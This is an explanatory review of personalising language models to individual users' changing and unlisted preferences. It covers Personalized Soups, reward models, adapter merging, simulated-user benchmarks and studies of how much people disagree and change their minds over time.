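# Declarative and continual personalisation of AI models: learning preferences that nobody listed in advance and that change over time

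## What is the difference between declarative and continual personalisation?

Personalisation of a language model means fitting its answers to one user instead of to users in general. For the same question, one person may want two sentences and no small talk, while another wants the background and a joke. Researchers have often handled this by listing a few ways answers can differ, such as length or tone, and training a model to follow whichever combination a user wants. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, called this "declarative" personalisation and acknowledged that their own work was an example. They contrasted it with the preferences of real people, which change over time and may not appear on any list. Continual personalisation tries to keep up with these preferences. The system keeps learning from one user during use, adding new preferences and revising outdated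 ones.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Most of this work starts from comparisons, which record which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are popular because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Comparisons also lose a lot of information. Some early projects asked people to grade their preference on an eight-point scale, but the training reduced the grade to a win or loss. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that a comparison doesn't record the reason for the choice and can't capture a preference that the two answers don't raise.

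A reward model turns comparisons into scores. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. Developers train it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which ties the difference between two scores to the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

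The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because only the difference between scores matters. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model that generates the answers is called the policy. Developers first train it to follow instructions, then train a reward model on comparisons. Finally, the policy generates answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to favour high-scoring answers. A penalty of strength β keeps the policy close to its starting point so that it does not drift into strange text that merely scores well.

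### Why one reward model favours the majority

Nothing in r(A) refers to the person reading. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A and 20% prefer B. A reward model that fits this split exactly gives A a lead of ln 4, or about 1.39 points, which is a fair summary of the vote. The minority disappears in the next step. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out the best possible policy under the usual penalty, and it raises the odds of the vote to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, odds of 4 to 1 become 4 to the tenth power, roughly a million to one. A policy that began with no leaning either way ends up writing A 99.9999% of the time. (Real training need not reach this optimum, but 0.1 is at the mild end of the values they report as typical, and a smaller β makes the policy still more lopsided.)

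With more than two answers, the scores follow a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved this for the case in which people differ in ways the data does not record. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the result assumes the ideal case of unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. "Averaging" is therefore a loose description, because each comparison counts as one win however strongly the person felt.

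Whether siding with the majority is a fault depends on why raters disagree. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of the pairs in the dataset they used, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. If so, siding with the majority removes errors from the data. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues instead that disagreement reflects real differences between people. It points out that someone in the minority on formality, detail and communication style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three.

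The reward model's scores are little help in deciding between these readings. In theory, the gap between its scores for two answers should shrink as annotators disagree more, but *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the gap was about as large when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label.

The obvious fix is to make the reward depend on the user. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes the reward as r(x, y, u), a function of the prompt x, the answer y and the user u, and looks for a separate policy for each user. This allows two people to score the same answer in opposite ways. But the formula has no variable for time, so it treats each user's preferences as fixed.

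### Adapters, and what new training can destroy

Keeping a full copy of a large model for every user would cost too much, so many methods train a small set of extra weights for each user, called an adapter, and leave the main model frozen. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts the size of these adapters at under 1% of the model's parameters. To serve a different person, the system loads that person's adapter.

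*SPRInG* (2026) distinguishes static personalisation, which trains an adapter once on a snapshot of the user's history and then freezes it, from continual personalisation, which keeps training the adapter as new interactions come in. *WASP* (2026) adds two conditions that a working service would need to meet. The system may use only evidence from before the current request, and the computation needed for an update should depend on the amount of new data, not on the length of the user's whole history.

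Continued training risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses behaviour it learned earlier when it trains on something new. Because the same weights serve many purposes, a change that suits new data can undo what the model learned from earlier data. Guan and colleagues list forgetting among the main difficulties of personalising a model through its weights. They are referring to the loss of general abilities, but a user's earlier preferences are equally at risk.

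### The 2023 passage

Jang and colleagues worked with six preferences in three opposed pairs. An answer could suit a schoolchild or a PhD student, be concise or fully informative, and be friendly or unfriendly. They trained a separate policy for each preference and merged the ones a user wanted. Section 4.4 of their paper, on scaling to new preferences, concedes that this is still "declarative" personalisation, because they had defined the preferences beforehand in order to measure how well the methods performed. The passage then makes three claims in quick succession:

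1. In the real world, people may not be bound by predefined preferences.
2. People's preferences might change over time, which requires continual learning of new preferences.
3. Truly personal models may therefore require training on an "infinite" number of preferences.

Jang and colleagues hedge all of these claims with "may" and "might", and the passage cites no evidence. One claim is about the range of things people can care about, another is about change over time, and the claim about infinity is a conclusion from the other two. Lambert, writing later, says more bluntly that human preferences "constantly drift".

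That conclusion is the weakest part. It holds for a method that needs separate training for each preference, as theirs does with one policy per preference. It would not hold for a method that could work out an unfamiliar preference from feedback without a dedicated round of training. Change alone doesn't make the list of preferences infinite either. A user who switches between short and long answers every month for the rest of her life needs only two entries. The phrase "continual learning of new preferences" covers both learning a preference that was never on the list and noticing that a listed one has changed, and a system could be good at either and bad at the other. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate problems. It objects that methods like that of Jang and colleagues need their dimensions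 defined in advance, and separately that current approaches treat personalisation as a static task.

The vocabulary is also ambiguous about who declares the preferences. The abstract of *Personalized Soups* describes personalisations "declared as desirable by the user", but in section 4.4 "declarative" describes what the researchers fixed before the experiment. The two senses differ when a user asks for something no researcher listed, or when the system has to infer a listed preference that the user never states. From here on, "declarative" means that somebody wrote down the set of preferences before training or testing, as in section 4.4.

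### Notation, and four kinds of case

Let $u_t$ be a user's preference state at time $t$, meaning whatever makes one answer better than another for her at that moment. The system never observes $u_t$, so it holds an estimate, $\hat{u}_t$, which might be adapter weights or a page of written notes. Let $D$ be the set of preference dimensions, the ways in which answers can differ and people can disagree. In declarative personalisation, $D$ is a finite list, $\{d_1, \dots, d_n\}$, and the estimate gives the user's position on each of its $n$ entries. When preferences are unbounded, no such list exists, and the estimate may have no place for something the user cares about.

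Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, use the same split between a hidden state and an estimate, and distinguish two ways the estimate can be wrong. It can be incomplete, as when the system has never learned what a new user likes to drink, or out of date, as when its memory lists Coke but the user now prefers Sprite. A system can often detect a missing preference and ask about it, but an outdated entry looks the same as a correct one until the user complains.

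A user's choices can vary without a change in $u_t$, because a preference can depend on circumstances. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a user wants tea when she is sleepy. Her choices differ from day to day but the rule behind them stays the same, so the state has to include the rule. Preferences can also change suddenly or gradually. For their proofs, Liang and colleagues assume a limited number of sudden switches with stability in between, while *SPRInG* describes real interactions as noisy and the drift in them as gradual. One correction can fix the estimate after a sudden switch, but no single correction is enough for gradual drift.

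Whether D is listed and whether $u_t$ changes are independent questions, which gives four cases.

| | Preference stays fixed | Preference changes |
|---|---|---|
| **On a list made in advance** | A lawyer sets the tone to "formal" and never touches the setting again. | A student who chose "simple explanations" wants expert ones by her final year. |
| **On no list** | A man has always disliked explanations that use sports as a comparison. | A cook wants recipes ordered so that he can wash up as he goes, until he buys a dishwasher. |

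Declarative methods cover the top row. A continual method may cover only the top right-hand cell, since it can keep learning from a user while relying on preferences listed in advance. For example, *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports a model that learned three preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones, but the experimenters had chosen the preferences and decided when each would appear. The bottom right-hand cell is the case Jang and colleagues had in mind, where a person's preferences are unlisted and also change.

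Ruth, an invented user, goes through most of these situations in six months. In January she opens a settings menu with options for length, formality and level of expertise, and chooses short answers. The system's estimate of her preferences is correct, so a declarative method works well for her.

In March she begins reading the answers aloud to her father, whose sight is failing. She now wants text that is easy to follow when read aloud, without tables, brackets or abbreviations. The menu has no option for this, and she may never put it into words; she just passes over the answers that trip her up. The system receives her choices but not her reasons. If the answer with the table was also the longer one, a system that tracks only length, formality and expertise will tend to learn that she wants shorter answers and shorten them further, even though length was not the problem.

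By June, Ruth's father looks forward to the readings, and she wants long answers. Length is one of the listed settings, so she could change it herself. If she doesn't, the system's estimate is still "short", based on months of evidence, some of which was accurate when she gave it. A continual system has to change that estimate after only a few recent signals. It also has to preserve her preference for text she can read aloud, which is as strong as ever even though she may not have signalled it for weeks. If the update that lengthens the answers also brings back the tables, the system has forgotten a preference she still has.

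## How does personalisation with a predefined preference set work, and how far does it scale?

Jang and colleagues built Personalized Soups to solve problems like Ruth's settings menu in January. In machine learning, a "soup" is a model made by averaging the weights of several others. They published the method in October 2023 and ran it on Tulu-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, so its win rates are for a small model from three years ago. The resources it needs grow with the number of preferences in the same way whatever the model.

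### Six preferences and eight simulated users

The six preferences are pairs of options on three dimensions: expertise, informativeness and style. A simulated user takes one option from each pair, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. For instance, one user might want thorough, friendly answers that a schoolchild could follow.

Each preference needed its own comparisons. Jang and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from a public collection of instructions and had a larger model, Tulu-30B, write the answers, with the preference stated in the prompt. GPT-4, in place of human annotators, received one preference at a time and picked the answer that fitted it better. Training only on pairs of answers that followed the preference had given less robust results, so they added a neutral answer and one that went against the preference, which made four comparisons per prompt. GPT-4 decided one of them,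 and the type of answer determined the order in the other three. No person expressed any of these preferences, so the disagreement in the data is artificial.

Training aims at a weighted sum of rewards:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,(w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n)$$

Here $r_i$ is an answer's score on preference $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight given to that preference. Ordinary RLHF in effect uses the same weights for everyone. Personalisation lets them vary between users, and in these experiments each weight is either on or off. A user who wants short answers has "concise" switched on and "thorough" switched off.

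### One prompted policy or six merged ones

Prompted multi-objective reinforcement learning (P-MORL) trains a single policy that takes the user's preferences from its prompt. During training, the three preferences appear as text after the question. The reward model scores the answer once for each preference, and the reward is the average of the three scores. Training covers all eight combinations of preferences.

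Personalized Soups trains six policies, one per preference, and none of them ever sees a combination. When a user picks three preferences, the system averages the weights of the three matching policies:

$$\theta_{\text{user}} = w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2 + w_3\theta_3, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1$$

Each θ stands for all the numbers in one policy's network. Suppose training for "concise" raised one of those numbers by 0.6, training for "friendly" lowered it by 0.3, and training for "PhD level" left it unchanged. An equal merge averages these changes, so it raises the number by 0.1. The system merges every number in the adapters this way, without further training.

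Averaging the weights of two good networks may not produce a good network. *LEMUR* (2026) reports a failure with a simulated running robot. Two simulated teachers had similar preferences, weighing two goals 60/40 and 40/60, and the policies trained for them started from the same initial weights. Averages of the two policies still gave no adequate compromise. The suggested reason is that averaging relies on models staying in one connected region of weight space, where the straight line between two good models doesn't pass through bad ones. Averaging is more likely to work for language model adapters, because each adapter makes a small change to the same pretrained network.

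### What the judges preferred

Jang and colleagues tested the methods on 50 open-ended questions. They compared each pair of methods on every question for all eight simulated users, which gave 400 comparisons per pair. GPT-4 judged all 400, and 24 crowdworkers judged 240. Judges considered each of the three preferences separately, and the method that did better on more of them won the comparison. Each method's win rate excludes ties and is averaged over its five opponents.

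| Method | Win rate, GPT-4 judging | Win rate, people judging |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-7B, told nothing about preferences | 44.04% | 42.36% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.57% | 46.71% |
| Preferences in the prompt, no extra training | 51.68% | 44.74% |
| Imitation of the answers GPT-4 picked | 52.99% | 52.20% |
| P-MORL | 52.49% | 58.70% |
| Personalized Soups | 55.23% | 55.29% |

In the published average win rates, Soups ranks first with GPT-4 as the judge and P-MORL ranks first with human judges. In direct comparisons between the two, Soups won 174 to 154 with GPT-4 judging, and P-MORL won 86 to 67 with people judging. With so few decided comparisons, chance can move the first result by about 5 percentage points either way and the second by about 8, so neither is clearly different from a draw. Some of the published human win rates also don't match the raw counts in the paper's appendix. The human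 averages recalculated from those counts are 57.5% for imitation, 57.2% for P-MORL and 54.2% for Soups, which keeps P-MORL ahead of Soups but moves imitation from third place to first.

The evaluation design probably makes the trained policies look slightly better than they are. Jang and colleagues saved several versions of each policy during training and kept the one with the highest reward on the same 50 questions they used for the final test. The judges also scored answers only on the three preferences, so a false answer could win. When asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, the merged policy for a user who likes simple, concise, sassy answers said it was neither and added, "It is a plant! Duh!"

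The researchers then asked GPT-4 which answers it preferred in general, without mentioning the user's preferences. Ordinary RLHF ranked first, Soups and P-MORL were roughly level with the unmodified Tulu-7B, and prompting without training did much worse. The personalised models therefore missed the gain in general helpfulness that RLHF would have brought. Part of that loss comes from following the user's requests, since few judges with no stated preference would favour an unfriendly answer.

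### What each new preference costs

To test how the methods scale, Jang and colleagues added two styles, sassy and sarcastic, bringing the total to four and the number of preference combinations to 2 × 2 × 4 = 16. They retrained P-MORL on all 16, while Soups needed only two new policies and no changes to the old ones. Soups won 59.06% of the decided comparisons. However, GPT-4 was the only judge in this round, and it had already favoured Soups in the direct comparison where people favoured P-MORL, so the gain in quality is less well established than the reduction in training.

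The paper says that P-MORL scales as O(2ⁿ) and Soups as O(n), where n is the number of preferences. O(2ⁿ) is a valid but loose upper bound. With two options per dimension, n preferences make n/2 dimensions, and a user picks one option from each, so there are $2^{n/2}$ combinations. Six preferences give 8 combinations, compared with 64 under the paper's formula.

| Dimensions | Preferences, each with its own policy (n) | Combinations ($2^{n/2}$) | Paper's upper limit ($2^n$) |
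|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 64 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 trillion |

The corrected number of combinations still grows exponentially. Each new dimension doubles it but adds only two policies to Soups, so ten dimensions require 20 training runs for 1,024 combinations.

However, this comparison assumes that a prompted policy must be trained on every combination of preferences. Jang and colleagues did not test P-MORL on combinations left out of its training, so they don't know how many it could have done without. Other prompted models are not trained on most combinations. For example, *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) used a model that takes preference weights as input, such as 50% helpfulness, 30% harmlessness and 20% humour. Those weights vary continuously,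 so no training run could cover them all.

### What linear cost leaves unsolved

Somebody still has to name each preference. A developer then writes a criterion for it, generates answers, collects labels, and trains a reward model and a policy. Before any of this could be done for Ruth's preference in March for text she can read aloud, somebody would have to realise that she has it. A preference held by one user takes as much work to add as one held by millions. The number of training runs grows linearly with the number of preferences, which Jang and colleagues say makes personalisation feasible, but ten thousand preferences would still need ten thousand runs.

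Averaging also weakens each preference as users ask for more of them. If the weights are equal, merging three policies leaves each with a third of its effect, and merging ten leaves each with a tenth. The scaling test didn't measure this weakening, because sassy and sarcastic joined an existing dimension and every merged model still contained only three policies.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, give a formula for the shrinkage. Suppose the changes stored in each adapter have the same variance σ², and any two adapters have correlation ρ. An equal merge of k adapters then has variance

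$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

For ten unrelated adapters (ρ = 0), this is a tenth of the original variance, so the typical change to a weight shrinks to about a third. When adapters change the weights in similar directions, the changes shrink less, but each adapter also adds less that the others don't already provide.

In tests on knowledge and reasoning tasks, Wang and colleagues found that the gains from merging levelled off at about four to six adapters. With one merging method, accuracy on a set of commonsense questions rose from 64.5% with two adapters to 71.1% with six, then slipped to 69.9% with ten. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that gains slow at five or six. That figure may not apply to preferences, though, because these adapters hold skills such as algebra or chemistry. A model can have both of those skills at once, but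 it can't be both witty and unfriendly.

Training each adapter for longer does not solve this problem. In the language tests of *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), longer training raised the accuracy of the separate models from 78.2% to 81.9% but lowered the accuracy of the merged models by at least 2.4% with every merging method tested.

Adapters for different values can also conflict. In *MAPES*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained one adapter each for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. They calculated the direction in which each value would move the model's weights, and these directions disagreed in sign on about 71% of the weights they examined. The directions were moderately aligned overall, but a plain average of the adapters cancels some of what each one learned.

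A plain average of the four adapters still beat the original model on Kim and Lee's overall score for all four models they tried. But it lowered three of the models' scores on an instruction-following test, even though instruction-following was one of the four merged values. The largest fall was for Qwen2.5-7B, from 39.7% to 34.9%. Kim and Lee's full method scored 39.9% with the same model. It replaces the plain average with a merge that gives more weight to changes that help each adapter's own value, and then trains the merged model further. Ordinary preference training after the merge accounted for most of the recovery in their experiments. This extra training is practical for Kim and Lee because they make one merged model for everyone. Soups makes a different merged model for every combination, so if each needed its own extra training, the number of training runs would again grow exponentially.

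Finally, Soups can handle only some changes to a user's existing preferences. If Ruth tells the system in June that she now wants long answers, it can swap the "concise" policy for the "thorough" one and merge again in moments. But it can't detect the change if she says nothing, and it can't adjust what a preference means to her. Suppose she still wants friendly answers but has tired of the jokes. The "friendly" policy learned friendliness and humour from a single criterion, so the developers would have to relabel the data and retrain the policy for everyone, or define another preference and train a policy for it.

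### Later work on the weights

Much of the later research keeps the predefined list of preferences but changes how the system finds a user's weights. Oh and colleagues object that methods like Soups ask people to state their priorities as numbers, which few can do. Their method, AMPLe, shows the user two answers at a time and infers the weights from her choices. It starts by treating all possible sets of weights as equally likely. After each choice, it lowers the probability of the sets that conflict with that choice but doesn't rule them out, so one mistaken choice can't eliminate the correct weights. It then picks the next pair so that, given her choices so far, the user is about equally likely to prefer either answer. This way, each choice counts against about half of the sets that are still plausible.

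AMPLe needs the attributes and their reward functions in advance, and the experiments use three or four attributes. Oh and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the user's true weights as choices accumulate, but the proof assumes that those weights stay fixed. Older choices count as much as recent ones in the estimate.

*Spectral Souping* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026), a method from Google, also learns the mixing weights from comparisons, but it can combine the policies' outputs instead of their parameters. For each next word, it starts from the original model's scores and adds a share of each specialised policy's adjustment. The shares can be negative and needn't sum to one, so adding a policy doesn't automatically shrink the others' shares.

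Chow and colleagues prepared between 15 and 32 policies for each of three tasks. Averaged over simulated users, the mixtures reached 72% to 88% of the performance of a model trained separately for each user, and they did better than Soups even when the researchers tuned the weights for Soups. Performance dropped sharply when only 7 policies remained for general questions, 5 for image prompts and 13 for sleep coaching. The 30 policies for general questions were different weightings of four attributes, so the library may have to be larger than the list of attributes suggests.

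*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest adapter libraries, with 29 adapters for summarising radiology reports, 21 for captioning images and 16 for writing stories. Each adapter was trained for one predefined quality measure. The method estimates a user's weights from comparisons and uses them to merge the adapters. After 100 comparisons per simulated user, its outputs beat those from merging the adapters with equal weights in 91.7% of decided cases for radiology, 77.1% for captions and 64.3% for stories. The only human evaluation was by one author, who judged answers while following two different descriptions of a user.

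An equal merge of 29 adapters is a weak baseline, because each adapter keeps about 3% of its effect. Shen and colleagues also compared their personalised merge with a separate policy trained for each simulated user on the same 100 comparisons. The personalised merge won only 37.9% of decided cases for radiology, 7.9% for captions and 36.1% for stories. With 500 comparisons, it won more often than it lost for radiology and roughly tied for stories, but it still lost far more often than it won for captions. Merging avoids a training run for each user, but these results suggest that it often produces worse outputs than a separate policy.

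The method starts from equal weights and moves away from them only as evidence comes in. In all three tasks, at both 100 and 500 comparisons, the simulated users preferred outputs from a simpler estimate without that pull towards equal weights. This is consistent with the idea that spreading the weights too evenly does harm, but doesn't prove it. Even if the estimate is perfect, someone who cares 70% about clarity and 30% about style won't necessarily get that balance from a 70/30 merge. Shen and colleagues have to assume that the merge weights and the resulting balance match to argue that their merge is the best available.

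Prompting has held up better than the 2023 results suggested. In the same study, another model read the 100 comparisons, wrote down the principles that seemed to explain them, and put those principles in the prompt of the unmerged base model. The merged model beat this prompted model in 63.9% of decided cases for radiology, but only 50.2% for captions and 52.0% for stories. A short text therefore did about as well as a library of adapters on two of the three tasks. Xie and colleagues also describe models trained to follow values that users write in their own words, so users aren't limited to P-MORL's fixed phrases and can ask for something no researcher listed. But they have to know what they want and be able to describe it, so Ruth may never write such a prompt.

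*MTA* (2025) also merges adapters, but nobody has to name the preferences they represent. It stores adapters trained on a set of "anchor" users, compares a new user's writing history with theirs, and blends the adapters of the closest matches, giving more weight to the more similar anchors. The blend can still only draw on the stored anchors, and it depends on people with similar histories wanting similar answers. Ruth's history in March would look much as it did in February, before she started reading to her father, so MTA would give her much the same blend.

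## How do real people's preferences differ from the ones in benchmarks?

Ruth is an invented user, like most of the users in tests of personalisation methods. Recruiting people for every experiment would be slow and expensive, and researchers would have no way to look up what those people truly prefer, so they write the preferences themselves or have a language model generate them. This lets them decide how much their users disagree. The invented users also tend to be perfectly consistent and to keep the same preferences throughout. There is little data from real people on disagreement, consistency or change, but it is enough to show where invented users are misleading.

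### How the benchmarks make their users

In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) built PrefEval, a set of 3,000 pairs, each with a preference and a later question, on 20 everyday topics such as restaurants, pets and fitness. Only 1,000 pairs are distinct, because each preference appears in three forms: a plain statement, a choice among options the assistant offers, and a passing remark in a longer chat. They drafted the pairs with GPT-4 and two Claude models, then curated them by hand. They designed each question so that an ordinary answer would probably go against the preference. For example, a user who dislikes jazz asks for travel recommendations in New Orleans.

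PrefEval tests each preference in isolation, without a fuller profile of the user. The main difficulty for models is applying the preference without a reminder. On restaurant questions asked ten turns after the user stated a preference, GPT-4o followed it 7% of the time, but 98% of the time when the prompt included a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences. Zhao and colleagues also tested conflicting preferences on five topics, but in those tests the user states both preferences and the later one counts as correct.

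PersonalLLM, by Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, avoids naming preferences at all. It has 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight answers from strong models of the time. A simulated user is a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models:

$$r_u(x, y) = w_{u,1}\,r_1(x, y) + \dots + w_{u,10}\,r_{10}(x, y)$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_{10}$ are the scores that the ten reward models give answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $w$ are user $u$'s weights. Each random draw of weights creates a new user, so the number of users is unlimited. Their preferences vary more than those produced by the usual method, which has a model judge answers while playing a described persona. A majority of users preferred the same answer on only about half of the prompts, compared with nearly 90% for personas.

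However, developers generally train reward models to predict what people like on the whole, so much of this variety may come from differences between ten estimates of the same thing. Zollo and colleagues found that the spread of opinion in their simulated population closely matched real survey answers, but this doesn't show that any one simulated user resembles a real person. They acknowledge that the personas are only partly realistic, and they leave preferences that change over time to future work.

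*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its simulated users biographies. Its benchmark, RealPref, has 100 profiles generated with help from GPT-4.1, each with ten preferences and three more that supposedly follow from them. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics is assumed to want eco-friendly cleaning products too, but real people are not always so consistent. Some of the conversations show a preference forming, as when a user is happy to try something, has an experience that changes her mind, and reveals her new view over several later chats. However, that new preference never changes afterwards. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic users may miss the unpredictability of human behaviour and that these users' preferences, though diverse, are finite.

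PrefEval and RealPref both favour preferences that are hard to guess. Guo and colleagues told their generator to avoid predictable ones, such as disliking fast food, because a model could get those right by common sense. This is sensible for testing whether a model uses what a user has told it, but it means the benchmarks can't show how often real people want something unusual, or how often a good general answer would have satisfied them.

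### How much people disagree

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured disagreement between users in three datasets: Personalized Soups; PersonalLLM, in which eight reward models stand in for eight users; and real judgments from five people who compared summaries of Reddit posts. They counted how often any user disagreed with the others, and how often at least 30% of users opposed the majority. They then trained reward models on each dataset and tested how well these predicted the users' choices.

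| | Soups data | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 simulated | 8 reward models | 5 people |
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs where at least 30% oppose the majority | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| How often the majority vote matches a user's choice | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |
| Accuracy of one reward model for everyone | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Accuracy of a separate reward model per user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
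| Accuracy of a shared model with a learned code per user | 86% | 88% | 68% |

Users in the Soups data disagree on almost every comparison because their preferences come in opposed pairs. Their choices cancel out, so a single reward model does no better than chance. Any method that can tell the users apart then looks excellent.

The best personalised method beat the single model by 37 percentage points on the Soups data, 14 on PersonalLLM and only 4 on the judgments of real people. Even the 4 points may overstate the benefit, because the method beat a ready-made reward model, which scored 65% without any training on these judgments, by only 3 points. Training a separate model for each person did worse than the ready-made model. Dong and colleagues conclude that the benefit of personalisation depends heavily on the dataset.

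Averages can also hide poor results for the people who need personalisation most. One of the eight PersonalLLM users agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The single model predicted this user's choices with 35% accuracy, and the shared model with user codes, the best method on average, reached only 57%. A separate model reached 71% because it learned only from this user's data.

Dong and colleagues also warn that a reward model can get worse at judging safety and reasoning as it learns someone's tastes, which they call a "personalisation tax". Separate models trained on the Soups data fell from 92% to 82% on a safety test and from 84% to 77% on a reasoning test. But a single model trained on everyone's data fell further, to 70% and 58%, so at least some of the damage seems to come from training on these artificial, contradictory comparisons, whether or not the model is personalised.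 On the Reddit judgments, the separate models' scores did not fall on either test.

*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) reports a study in which 20 people judged the same 600 pairs of app screens generated by language models. On average, two participants chose the same screen 62.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. Agreement was 72% for forms, but only 54% to 57% for login screens, media players and a few other types.

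### How often people contradict themselves

Disagreement between people could come from different tastes or from careless choices. Asking the same person twice, without showing the first answer, would help to separate the two. If the participants in the app study had no individual tastes, they would repeat their own choices only 62.4% of the time, which is how often two different participants agreed. A higher repeat rate would be evidence that their tastes differ.

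Peng and colleagues came close to running this test. Thirteen of the participants returned to 106 pairs on which the group had split 10–10 or 11–9, and kept 92.7% of their choices. Two different people agreed on these pairs less than half the time. The participants saw their earlier choice and had to write a reason for it, which probably encouraged them to stand by it, so a blind retest would probably give a lower figure. But that figure would have to fall to about 50% before the differences between people disappeared.

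In their written reasons, some people kept mentioning readability and others visual polish, and some liked simple screens while others wanted complete ones. When Peng and colleagues randomly split the prompts in half, the balance between readability and polish in a person's reasons for one half strongly predicted the balance in the other, with a typical correlation of 0.92. The correlation for light against dark colour themes was 0.53, based on fewer people. This suggests that much of the disagreement is real, although people can give consistent reasons without making consistent choices.

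Dong and colleagues had no repeated judgments from the Reddit annotators, so their table has a question mark for consistency, the share of choices that a person would repeat. Consistency is 1 for the two synthetic datasets because a simulated user always gives the same answer to the same question. Dong and colleagues suggest that real people probably don't exceed 0.9, but this is a guess based on a standard for reliable questionnaires, which uses a different measure.

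Consistency matters because it limits what personalisation can achieve. Suppose a person makes a slip on a fraction e of her choices, with slips equally likely on every pair. She repeats a choice if she slips on both occasions or on neither:

$$P(\text{same choice twice}) = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

If she repeats 90% of her choices, e is about 5%, so a model that captured her tastes perfectly would predict about 95% of her choices. The majority vote matches the Reddit annotators' choices 81% to 87% of the time, so personalisation could add at most 8 to 14 percentage points. If people repeat only 80% of their choices, the limit drops to 89% and the possible gain to 2 to 8 points. Nobody knows which repeat rate is closer for these annotators.

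A slip can also look like a change of mind. If a user's preferences never change but she slips on 10% of her choices, she will contradict herself 18% of the time when she judges the same pair twice. A system that assumes her preferences have changed whenever two choices in a row go against what it has learned has about a 60% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 100 comparisons. Waiting for more evidence would reduce the false alarms but make the system slower to notice a real change.

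Simulated users who never make mistakes when choosing are easier to learn from. In Dong and colleagues' tests on PersonalLLM, one method needed only 30 comparisons from a new user to reach 83% accuracy, close to the 85% reached by models trained on each user's full data. The method would probably need more comparisons from real people, because some of their choices would contradict their actual preferences.

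People probably make more slips when the options are close. Dong and colleagues cite research showing that people answer less consistently when they have no strong opinion or when the options are nearly the same. The app study indirectly supports this, because choices that participants marked as strong matched the majority 77.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for weak ones. A system could therefore give strong choices more weight, but it would need to learn how each person uses the scale, since one participant marked almost none of the choices as strong and another marked 94% of them.

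### How much preferences change in three months

PrefEval, PersonalLLM and RealPref don't estimate how often people's preferences change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice such changes. To set a realistic rate of change for its simulated users, the researchers followed 160 people for 13 weeks.

The participants completed seven surveys, about two weeks apart. In each survey, they used a seven-point scale to rate 52 everyday preferences about things such as food, daily routine, risk and planning. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated those. In the next survey, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again. The published dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

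Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, such as from neutral to the top of the scale. Of the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this definition (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%).

This figure depends heavily on the cut-off. With a cut-off of two points instead of three, it would be 45.7%, and with four points it would be 6.6%. The paper also reports that the ratings it counted as changed moved by 3.64 points on average, but that average had to be at least 3 because smaller moves weren't counted.

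A more serious problem is that the 17.5% figure has no comparison group. It includes all large changes that followed an event, even any that would have happened anyway. Participants had chosen six preferences they thought the event might affect, and that expectation could also have influenced their second ratings. The appendix reports no measure of how much ratings vary without an event.

Without a retest, we can't tell how much the ratings would have changed by chance. Suppose the events had no effect, and each rating had a 13% chance of landing at least three points from its earlier value. If the six ratings varied independently, then by a rough calculation about 18% of events would still count as changing preferences. Ratings may be steadier than this.

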